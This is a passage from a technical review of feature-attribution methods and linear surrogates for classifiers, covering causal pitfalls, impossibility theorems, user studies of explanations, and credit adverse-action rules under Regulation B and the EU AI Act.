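Even if a feature is related to the class, the relationship need not be causal. Weichwald and colleagues show that the causal conclusions researchers can draw depend on how the experiment was done. Suppose researchers randomly choose which picture a person sees, then record brain activity. If a region's activity differs between the pictures, the picture must have affected that region, either directly or through other regions. An activation pattern can support this conclusion if the variables are jointly normally distributed, because uncorrelated variables are then also independent.

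A classifier's weights don't show which regions the picture affects. A suppressor can have a large weight even though the picture has no effect on it. The weight can also be zero for a region that the picture does affect. For example, if the picture changes region A and A then changes region B, B may add no information about the picture beyond what A provides.

The conclusions are weaker when the brain activity comes first, as when researchers predict which hand a person is about to move. An unmeasured process could influence both the recorded region and the movement, so a relationship between them doesn't prove that the region causes the movement. Weichwald and colleagues find that a lack of any relationship can rule a region out as a cause, assuming that separate causal effects don't cancel exactly.

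Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which a harmful conclusion would be easy to draw. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified model,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where carbohydrates are in grams and diabetes is 1 or 0. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes if the patient has eaten nothing, because the expected reading without diabetes would be 85. After 100 grams of carbohydrates, 125 is the expected reading without diabetes. The more the patient has eaten, the less likely a given reading makes diabetes.

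In the Shapley values for this problem, a large breakfast therefore counts as evidence against diabetes. This uses the information correctly, but it doesn't mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Eating a larger breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes, even though entering one into the classifier lowers its score.

Martin and Haufe propose computing Shapley values as if someone had set the other features from outside instead of observing them. If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it no longer gives any information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast correctly gets a contribution of zero. The method still considers features together, so it can detect a case like exclusive-or, unlike an analysis of one feature at a time. But researchers have to supply a diagram of what causes what, and they generally can't tell from observational data alone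 which diagram is right.

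## Does a linear summary predict what the classifier does on other inputs?

People often use the explanation of one prediction to work out how the classifier's output would change if the input were different. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether the watermark on an X-ray affects its classifier's output. These questions are only about the classifier, so answering them doesn't require knowing about causes in the world. But two classifiers can have the same explanation at an input and respond in opposite ways when that input changes.

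### Same contributions, opposite behavior

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the contributions add up to the score at the input minus the average score over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. A linear method can still explain nonlinear classifiers. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

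With only one feature, completeness alone determines its contribution. If the feature's value is 2 and the baseline is 0, the contribution is the score at 2 minus the score at 0, whatever the scores in between.

| Score | Contribution at x = 2 | If x increases slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | The score rises |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | The score falls |
| x up to x = 1, then 1 | 1 | The score stays the same |
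| x up to x = 1, then 2 − x | 0 | The score falls |

A contribution of 1 is compatible with all three responses, and a contribution of 0 doesn't mean the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

### Reading contributions as a hypothesis test

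To rule out the possibility that a better way of reading the contributions would give the right answer, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the contributions and has to decide whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the score. The user may follow any rule, including one that involves chance. The rule's *specificity* is the probability of answering "raises" when that is true, and its *sensitivity* is the probability of answering "lowers" when that is true. Both are calculated for the classifier on which the rule does worst.

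Flipping a coin gives 50% for each, and always answering "raises" gives 100% and 0%, so both ways of guessing total 100%. By the theorem, no rule gives a higher total if the set of possible classifiers is rich enough.

The proof needs only two classifiers like those in the first two rows of the table. They have the same contributions, so any rule outputs "lowers" with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p, so their sum is at most 1.

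The argument extends to many features by using a score that depends on only one of them. By linearity and completeness, the other features contribute zero. The remaining feature's contribution is the score at the input minus the average score over the baseline, so changing the function far from the input can give that feature any contribution without affecting the behavior nearby. This works if the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about and the set of classifiers includes functions made of a few linear pieces, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent.

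The contributions don't reliably predict the effect of even small changes to the input, because they still depend on the score at the baseline. The gradient doesn't depend on the baseline, and it does predict the effect of small enough changes. Complete and linear methods can fail right at the input, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues guarantees only that an explanation fails in some neighborhood, which may extend far from the input.

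The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often a contribution has the wrong sign. They considered scores of the form a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and concluded that the contribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For example, if n is 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the slope is 2a − 1 and the contribution is 0.36a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

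This result depends on the baseline more than their stated condition suggests. If the baseline is always 0.8, the condition still holds, but the contribution is 0.36a − 0.2 and the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks trained on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and types of wine, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks for each dataset and chose 20 test inputs. At each input, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in both directions. They recorded whether increasing or decreasing the feature gave a higher average score, and whether the score varied unusually widely, then tried to predict both results from the explanations.

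SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

The results for tabular data depend partly on how the researchers read the contributions. They took a larger positive contribution as a sign that increasing the feature raises the score, which can be wrong even for a linear classifier. If the weight is 2, the feature's value is −1 and the baseline is 0, the contribution is −2, although increasing the feature raises the score. Dividing the contribution by the feature's value minus the baseline would fix this. The problem may explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no value is then below it. However, people do read contributions in this simple way, and the theorem also covers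 every other way of reading them.

### Querying the classifier instead

Someone who can run the classifier can check its output on other inputs instead of inferring it from contributions. For example, running the two-feature classifier on (0,1) shows the effect of removing x1 from (1,1).

Questions about a whole range of values take more queries. Suppose a user wants to know whether the score changes by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ of the input, and knows that it can't change faster than L per unit. The user can run the classifier at n random values in the range and check whether the score has changed. Because the score can't jump, a change of size ε has to extend over a stretch of nearby values, which gives each query a fair chance of finding it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a test never raises a false alarm and detects a real change with probability

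1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the change, so five queries detect it 92% of the time. If ten features can change together, the chance per query falls to about 0.4^10, or one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% detection rate takes roughly 20,000 queries. That is a lot, but it isn't obviously worse than SHAP, which ran the classifier about 50,000 times for one input in their experiments on tabular data (500 combinations of features with 100 background cases each).

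The guarantee requires knowing the limit L, which users of a neural network may not know. The number of queries also grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits a specific question about a few features better than an open-ended request to explain a prediction.

### What can an explanation rule out?

Many people who receive an explanation, such as rejected loan applicants, can't run the classifier. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what these people learn from the explanation. The recipient knows the score at one input and a set of functions the classifier could be, such as all decision trees. The explanation rules out every function that would have had a different explanation at that input. The paper calls an explanation *informative* if the functions that remain form a less complex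 set.

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a set of functions can fit noise. To compute it, one draws n random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by flipping a coin, and finds the function in the set whose scores match the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that best match. If an explanation doesn't reduce it, the functions consistent with the explanation can fit random labels on other inputs as well as the original set could.

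An explanation can rule out some functions and still be uninformative. For example, a decision tree's score is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at an input rules out only the trees that split exactly there.

Smooth scores have a similar problem. Compare the two-feature classifier f with a classifier h that has an extra term:

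f = x1 + 2·x1·x2

h = x1 + 2·x1·x2 + 4·(1 − x2)²

At (1,1), f and h both have a score of 3 and a gradient of (3, 2), because the extra term and its slope are zero there. If x2 decreases slightly, both scores fall. But at (1,0), f is 1 and h is 5, so with a threshold of 2, removing x2 changes the label under f but not under h. Replacing the 4 with another number can give h any score at (1,0), so the gradient at (1,1) alone doesn't determine how removing x2 affects the score.

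In their general proof, Günther and colleagues start with the function that best fits the random labels. They change it only in a tiny area around the input being explained, to give it the required gradient there. This area contains none of the random inputs, so the function still fits the labels equally well. Gradients are therefore uninformative if the classifier could be any differentiable function with scores between −1 and 1. The same is true of polynomials of unlimited degree, and even of functions that are linear except for tiny, steep wiggles.

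SHAP uses scores from much more of the input space, but it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the average score and on the scores at points that share at least one feature value with that input. By fitting the random labels in small enough regions, a deep enough tree can still produce the required SHAP values. SHAP is also uninformative for additive models built from deep trees, although it recovers each function's contribution exactly.

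Another weakness of SHAP is that its values can depend on how the classifier scores unrealistic inputs. If two features are always equal in the data, changing the classifier's scores for inputs where they differ can change the SHAP values without changing the prediction for any real case.

### Conditions that make explanations informative

A gradient becomes informative if its size and its rate of change both have known limits. A limit on its size alone is not enough. Suppose a bank guarantees that the second derivative of its score is never larger than 2 in any direction. The tangent's value at (1,0) is 1, and the Taylor bound puts the score within 1 of that value, so the score is between 0 and 2. This rules out h, whose slope in x2 changes at a rate of 8.

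For SHAP, limiting the tree's depth is enough if the complexity measure uses enough random inputs. Because SHAP is complete, its values reveal the classifier's average score. A shallow tree has few regions, so fitting the random labels can use up all of them and force the tree's average to differ.

Developers can also add information to the explanation itself. They could certify that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input, which makes the gradient informative for any differentiable function with bounded gradients. They could also give a rule such as "income above 50,000 and no missed payments" and guarantee that every case it covers gets the same label. Such a rule is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, but not if it allows exceptions, however rare. OpenBox's explanations include the inequalities that define the region they apply to, so by the same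 reasoning they should be informative when that region has a positive probability.

Günther and colleagues doubt that current explanations without such guarantees are suitable for auditing, or for the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. Their negative results also apply to any number of explanations that are each uninformative on their own. The positive results are weaker than they may sound, because any reduction in complexity counts as informative. An informative explanation might still not answer the recipient's question.

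*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear attributions fail even on some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes assigning contributions to groups of features instead.

### Linear surrogates on new populations

A surrogate can match a classifier perfectly on one population and badly on another. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give an example with two perfectly correlated features, x1 and x2. The classifier gives a positive label when x2 is at least zero, and the surrogate does so when x1 is at least zero. The two models agree on every case in this population. In a population where the features are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, they would agree only half the time.

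Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on bail decisions from two states, school records from two districts and health records from two counties. They explained a neural network using data from one place, then measured how often the explanation predicted the network's label on data from the other. For LIME and SHAP, they kept the linear models for a few representative cases and, for each new case, used the model from the nearest representative case. They also fitted surrogates that minimize the worst error over a range of small shifts in the data.

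| Surrogate | Bail: same place → other place | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| One robust linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| Several robust linear models | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |

The single robust model's match to the network barely changed between places, but it was poor to begin with. Even after the shift, LIME matched the network as well or better on all three datasets. Using several robust models gave a closer match than LIME and SHAP in every new place, so fitting a surrogate to handle shifts helps if the surrogate is flexible enough.

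How well a linear surrogate matches a model on shifted inputs can also depend on the direction of the shift. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict California house prices in middle-income areas and fitted one linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² with the network was about 0.65 for middle-income areas and for the highest-income tenth, but 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth. Part of this drop could come from the network's predictions varying less at low incomes, which would lower R² even if the errors were the same size.

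### Simplified transformers

Researchers also replace parts of a neural network with simpler versions to study how it works. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified versions of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, behave like the originals on unfamiliar inputs. The simplified versions were not linear in the inputs, so the results are only indirect evidence about linear summaries.

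A transformer decides which earlier tokens to attend to by comparing vectors called queries and keys. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the vectors vary most (a low-rank version).
- They replaced each vector with the center of the nearest cluster of similar vectors.
- They left the vectors alone but put all the attention on the single best-matching token.

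One task was to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The original model was perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. A version with only four directions matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns, but differed considerably on new ones. A version with eight directions failed at some depths just beyond the training data, such as 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Studying only these simplified versions would have led someone to underestimate the original model.

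When all the attention was instead put on one token, the simplified model matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so a simplified model can also hide the original's failures.

The researchers then trained larger, four-layer models to predict the next character of Java code. The low-rank versions' predictions matched the original's less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat an earlier word. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language.

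A simplification can keep the strongest features and discard weaker ones that matter only for unfamiliar inputs. Fitting it on more varied data might help, since Friedman and colleagues chose the directions and clusters using only training data. But they simplified just one component at a time, and simplifying a whole network could widen the gaps between the simplified model and the original. Replacement models also depend on the text used to train their transcoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists as an open problem whether finding no sign of deception in a replacement model is good evidence that the original model is safe.

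### Predicting behavior from a model's internals

Two later studies predicted behavior on unfamiliar inputs more successfully, although neither used a linear summary of the whole model. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. On the training data, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the same answers as checking for proper nesting, so a model could learn either rule. The researchers then tested the models on strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested.

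Models whose attention tracked the nesting on ordinary strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. But this attention didn't always cause the behavior. For one common type of attention head, removing the pattern made the models follow the nesting rule more often. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on ordinary and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Switching off part of a model on ordinary inputs may therefore not show what that part does on other inputs.

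Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct. In one task, the model had to decide whether a price was within a given range, and the unfamiliar version replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The researchers located the internal values that the model uses to solve the familiar version. They then copied the corresponding values from each new question into the model while it processed familiar questions, and checked whether it gave the new question's answer. Across five tasks, this raised the average AUC for predicting correct answers by 13.84% over earlier methods. The method is useful for flagging likely errors, but it requires running the model on each new question, so it can't predict the model's response beforehand.

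### What do the theorems leave open?

The impossibility theorems prove that a rich set of functions contains classifiers for which an explanation is misleading, but they don't show how often training produces such classifiers. A network that could represent abrupt jumps may learn a fairly smooth score. Günther and colleagues note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, and a single linear form exactly matched one of Chu and colleagues' networks on nearly all the training images.

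The trained networks in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments and the drops in fidelity between states and counties are reasons not to assume that classifiers are simple in general. Showing that a particular classifier is simple requires evidence about that classifier, and someone who can run it can collect some. Suppose a surrogate and the classifier give the same label to 300 randomly chosen cases. If they disagreed on 1% of the population, they would agree on all 300 only about 5% of the time, so the true rate of disagreement is probably below 1%. This conclusion applies only to the population the cases came from, so a bank that starts lending in another country would have to repeat the test there.

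## Do linear summaries help people judge a classifier?

People may use a linear summary to predict a classifier's output, notice its mistakes, or decide whether to follow its advice. In experiments, feature contributions have clearly helped people predict the output, but mostly while the contributions were on the screen. The evidence that they help people notice mistakes or make better decisions is much weaker.

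### Predicting the classifier's output

Researchers usually test prediction by *forward simulation*, in which people see an input, often with an explanation, and predict the classifier's output. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, tested 335 people recruited online, who predicted a classifier's label from five features, such as a wine's alcohol content and pH.

One group saw no explanations. Another saw signed contributions from LIME or SHAP, drawn as bars pointing towards one label or the other. A third saw only the sizes of the contributions that supported the classifier's output, without being shown which label that was. In each of two sessions, participants practised on 10 cases with feedback and then predicted 36 without it. The groups with explanations saw them for half of the 36. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

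| Explanation | Income (LIME) | Forest type (SHAP) | Wine quality (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contributions, on screen | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Signed contributions, removed | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Supporting contributions only, on screen | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Supporting contributions only, removed | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| None | 68% | 58% | 61% |

People who could see signed contributions were 17 to 37 percentage points better at predicting the classifier's label than people who never saw an explanation. But they could often get the label just by adding up the contributions. In a preliminary study, students who thought aloud while using bars that showed signed contributions all chose the label with the larger total. This often works with SHAP, even for someone who doesn't know how the classifier treats alcohol or pH, because SHAP's contributions plus a baseline equal the classifier's score.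 LIME's contributions don't have to add up to the score, which may be why people did less well with them, although the datasets and classifiers also differed.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that people who had practised with explanations still did better after the bars were removed. Their significance tests support this in only one of six comparisons, for supporting contributions on wine. The researchers excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results come from people who already understood the display.

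In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves and asked them to predict the label a simulated AI would give each one. The label depended on whether the curve had a peak or a valley at a particular place. The explanation was a highlighted region, which showed participants where to look but not the rule. They had to work that out from 20 practice cases with feedback.

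The researchers varied how much of the highlighting covered the right place. Participants got 69.0% of the test cases right with 100% overlap, 62.5% with 85%, 54.4% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the benefit had gone at 70% overlap. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't settle whether small errors in an explanation matter.

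Even perfect highlighting helped only some participants, while others stayed near chance. Of the 51 participants who saw it, 14 correctly described the rule about peaks and valleys. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong rule, so good predictions don't prove that a person knows what the classifier uses. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was perfect.

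Baer and colleagues had no group without highlighting, so they couldn't test whether a poor explanation is worse than none. An experiment with image classifiers in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that it can be. Some participants saw heat maps that were made without using the classifier and marked only visually striking areas. They predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw no explanation.

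Hase and Bansal (2020) distinguished forward simulation from *counterfactual simulation*, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict what the classifier would do if the input changed. This prediction is closer to what a loan applicant wants to know, but people can't make it by adding up the original contributions. Contributions are also least reliable for this task, because classifiers with the same contributions can respond to a change in opposite ways.

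### Noticing the classifier's mistakes

Contributions describe how a score came about, whether or not the score is right. Noticing a mistake usually takes knowledge of the subject, because a person has to see that a contribution is unreasonable or that the classifier has missed something.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, make a total of 3,735 decisions about whether a case was risky. Participants saw the model's score either alone or with Shapley values calculated in one of eight ways, which differed in how they filled in missing features. They could disagree with the model, but they were much less likely to be right when its score was far from the truth.

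None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy. Depending on the version, the odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. For the best version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 70% of the time without explanations, the top of that range would raise their accuracy to about 80%.

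A review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians did substantially worse when the AI's advice was wrong, and often couldn't reliably tell correct advice from incorrect. Explanations often increased their trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made them more likely to accept wrong advice. Explanations may therefore help clinicians judge a system overall without helping them spot a particular mistake.

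More accurate explanations wouldn't necessarily solve this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) studied transparent linear models, whose weights are exact. According to Bin Rawshan and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations could make people worse at detecting the model's mistakes. One possible reason is that the extra numbers distract people from the unusual details of a case.

### Deciding whether to rely on the classifier

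Good reliance means following the classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Studies that measure only trust or acceptance can't show whether an explanation improves reliance, because the explanation may lead people to accept more wrong predictions as well as more correct ones.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications each. Participants received no AI advice, advice alone, or advice with one of four types of explanation, including feature weights. With feature weights, the estimated odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times those of the comparison group. The p-value was 0.035, which didn't meet the study's stricter significance threshold of 0.01, but the result is still weak evidence of a benefit.

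The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect on whether people followed its advice. High confidence multiplied the odds that they did by about 3.4. Participants were also more accurate when the AI's confidence was high, so following the advice more often wasn't necessarily a mistake.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People who received AI advice with an explanation were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people with no help. Compared with people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation, the advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), which would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. For explanations that showed feature contributions, the advantage was 0.11.

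The true benefit may be even smaller. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk.

Results conflict partly because studies use different comparison groups and tasks. If one group gets advice with an explanation and the other gets neither, a benefit that comes mostly from the advice can look like an effect of the explanation. In forward simulation, people predict the classifier's output, which signed contributions nearly reveal. Someone making a loan decision has to predict what will happen to the loan, and the contributions don't contain that outcome.

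Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, four of the eight versions significantly increased confidence, and the largest effect multiplied the odds of reporting higher confidence by 1.58. The added confidence could make analysts less willing to question a wrong score.

The choice of baseline changed how clear people found the explanations, even though the display stayed the same. Relative to the average explanation, setting missing features to zero multiplied the odds of a "clear" rating by 0.57, while drawing each missing feature independently from the data multiplied them by 1.52. Neither choice reliably changed accuracy, so people's preferences are a poor way to choose a baseline.

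Other studies measured only people's reactions. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for surgery. They accepted the AI's advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or no explanation. This suggests that doctors want reasons in medical terms, but greater acceptance is useful only if the advice is good.

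In *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026) showed 1,252 people different explanations of a linear model's well-being score. Every format, from charts to text, increased satisfaction. But satisfaction is weak evidence that people understood the model, because ratings often did not match accuracy in the experiment by Baer and colleagues.

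### Turning contributions into reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this duty to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the lender scored, and the lender can't leave out any principal reason.

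These notices are meant to discourage discrimination, but they also help applicants understand their situation. An applicant might learn, for example, that a recent change of job counted against them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes notices with up to four reasons, so a lender whose model uses dozens of features has to choose among them. One way is to use contributions:

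1. Choose one or more other applicants as a reference.
2. Divide the gap between the reference score and the refused applicant's score among the features, for example with Shapley values.
3. Rank the features that lowered the applicant's score.
4. Translate the highest-ranked ones into phrases such as "credit history too short".

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) compares the refused applicant with a reference point that the lender would accept, then divides the difference in predicted probability of default among the features. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) instead compares the refused applicant with several real applicants who passed, and averages the contributions. It puts the features into six groups, so each comparison takes only 64 runs of the model.

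Grouping makes the last step harder. If the group for credit cards and similar debt lowered the score, the cause could be a high balance, a low credit limit or using too much of the limit. The lender would still have to work out which one to name in the notice.

The choice of reference can change the ranking even when the model is linear. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 300 + 10 × years of credit history − 2 × percentage of card limit used

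and requires a score of 280. An applicant with 4 years of history who uses 50% of their card limit scores 240 and is below the pass mark. The table compares this applicant with two possible references.

| Reference | Years of history | Card limit used | Score | Points lost through history | Points lost through card use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant who just passed | 7 | 40% | 290 | 30 | 20 |
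| Average of all applicants | 6 | 30% | 300 | 20 | 40 |

The main reason is a short credit history when the comparison is with applicants who just passed, and high card use when it is with all applicants. Both calculations are exact because the points lost add up to the full gap, which is 50 in the first case and 60 in the second. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that an exact total doesn't show that the lender chose an appropriate reference.

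The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to compare applicants with either group. If this lender gave only the top reason, the applicant could receive either explanation. With more features, the choice of group could affect which ones appear in the list of four.

Neither ranking shows the easiest way to pass. The applicant needs 40 more points and could get them by adding four years of credit history or by cutting card use from 50% to 30%. Cutting card use is probably faster, but the first comparison ranks it second. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* notes that neither of the usual comparisons measures the applicant's distance from the decision boundary.

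With a nonlinear model, the ranking also depends on how the method divides interaction effects among features. Contributions measured relative to an average applicant can differ from the average of those measured relative to many real applicants. The reference group may also change over time. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* defines the group as people whose scores fall within a fixed range above the pass mark, so recalibrating the model can change who belongs to it.

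Lenders can also deliberately make an explanation look harmless, so a plausible list of reasons doesn't prove that the decision was fair.

### Legal duties in late 2026

The US duty to give reasons is in force and applies to complex models as well as simple scorecards. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that lenders that use AI can't rely on its sample checklist when the listed reasons aren't accurate or specific.

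The bureau's latest changes to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which removes the duty to give reasons. The first ends the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its effects on a group, even without intent. Another concerns discouraging people from applying for credit, and the third concerns credit programs for particular groups.

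Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system then has to explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A ranked list of contributions might cover some of those elements, but it wouldn't show whether an employee reviewed the score or could overrule it.

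Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). It is less clear when refused applicants can start using Article 86. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general start date is still August 2, 2026. Article 86 is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the one on high-risk systems. An applicant could therefore argue that the right already applies, while a lender could reply that it depends on high-risk rules that don't apply until December 2027.

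## Is the linear summary the classifier's reasoning?

When a lender tells an applicant why its model refused them, the applicant will probably assume that the model reasoned that way. A linear summary can match a classifier in three respects:

- *Output match*: the summary gives the same scores or labels on some set of inputs.
- *Response match*: when an input changes, the summary's score changes as the classifier's does.
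- *Mechanism match*: the summary reaches the score by the same steps.

A response is the difference between two outputs, so a summary that matches every one of the classifier's outputs also matches every response. It can still compute those outputs by different steps than the classifier does.

### Four programs with the same scores

The two-feature classifier gives scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3 at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). At least four programs do this:

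- "Multiply first" calculates x1·x2, doubles it and adds x1.
- "Add first" calculates 1 + 2·x2 and multiplies the result by x1.
- The ReLU network calculates ReLU(x1) + 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).
- The lookup table stores the four scores and returns the one in the matching row.

Least squares on the four inputs produces the same surrogate for every classifier, −0.5 + 2·x1 + x2. Its weights rank x1 above x2, which is a fair description of the scores. But the lookup table uses both features in the same way, to find a row, and does no addition.

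Testing more inputs distinguishes some of these programs. At (0.5, 0.5), multiply first gives 1, the ReLU network gives 0.5, and the lookup table has no matching row. But multiply first and add first give the same output for every pair of numbers. *How far can observation take us* calls a simplified model *observationally faithful* if it gives the same output as the original on every input in a stated domain. Add first is observationally faithful to multiply first over all pairs of numbers, even though it uses different steps.

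*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) states an assumption that would rule out such cases: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. This is a sensible test for a method meant to describe a model's responses, but it gives the wrong result for one meant to describe the model's steps, because a correct description of the lookup table has to differ from a correct description of the multiplication.

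### Must an explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions such as bail and parole need models that people can interpret from the start, partly because explanations of a black box "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the classifier completely could replace it, and any other explanation misrepresents the classifier for some inputs. Rudin adds that if an explanation disagrees with the classifier 10% of the time, people can trust neither.

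This argument works against a single simple model meant to cover every input, but not against a summary with a stated range. OpenBox's linear form for one region of a ReLU network is correct throughout that region, but it can't replace the network because other regions need other forms. The 10% is also less of a problem than it seems, since anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a given case.

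Rudin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a surrogate can agree with the classifier almost everywhere and use completely different features. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

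A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a classifier's score is the square of a person's number of past convictions. In group A, half the people have no convictions and half have two, while everyone in group B has one. The true scores are therefore 0, 4 and 1. A linear surrogate can reproduce all of them:

score = 2 × convictions − 1 (if the person is in group B)

The surrogate matches the classifier for everyone in the data, but it uses group membership, which the classifier ignores, to make up for a curve that a straight line can't represent. Changing a person's group while keeping their convictions the same would expose the error, because only the surrogate's score would change. Outsiders can't easily run this kind of check on a proprietary program.

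Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would have made ProPublica's inference less tempting.

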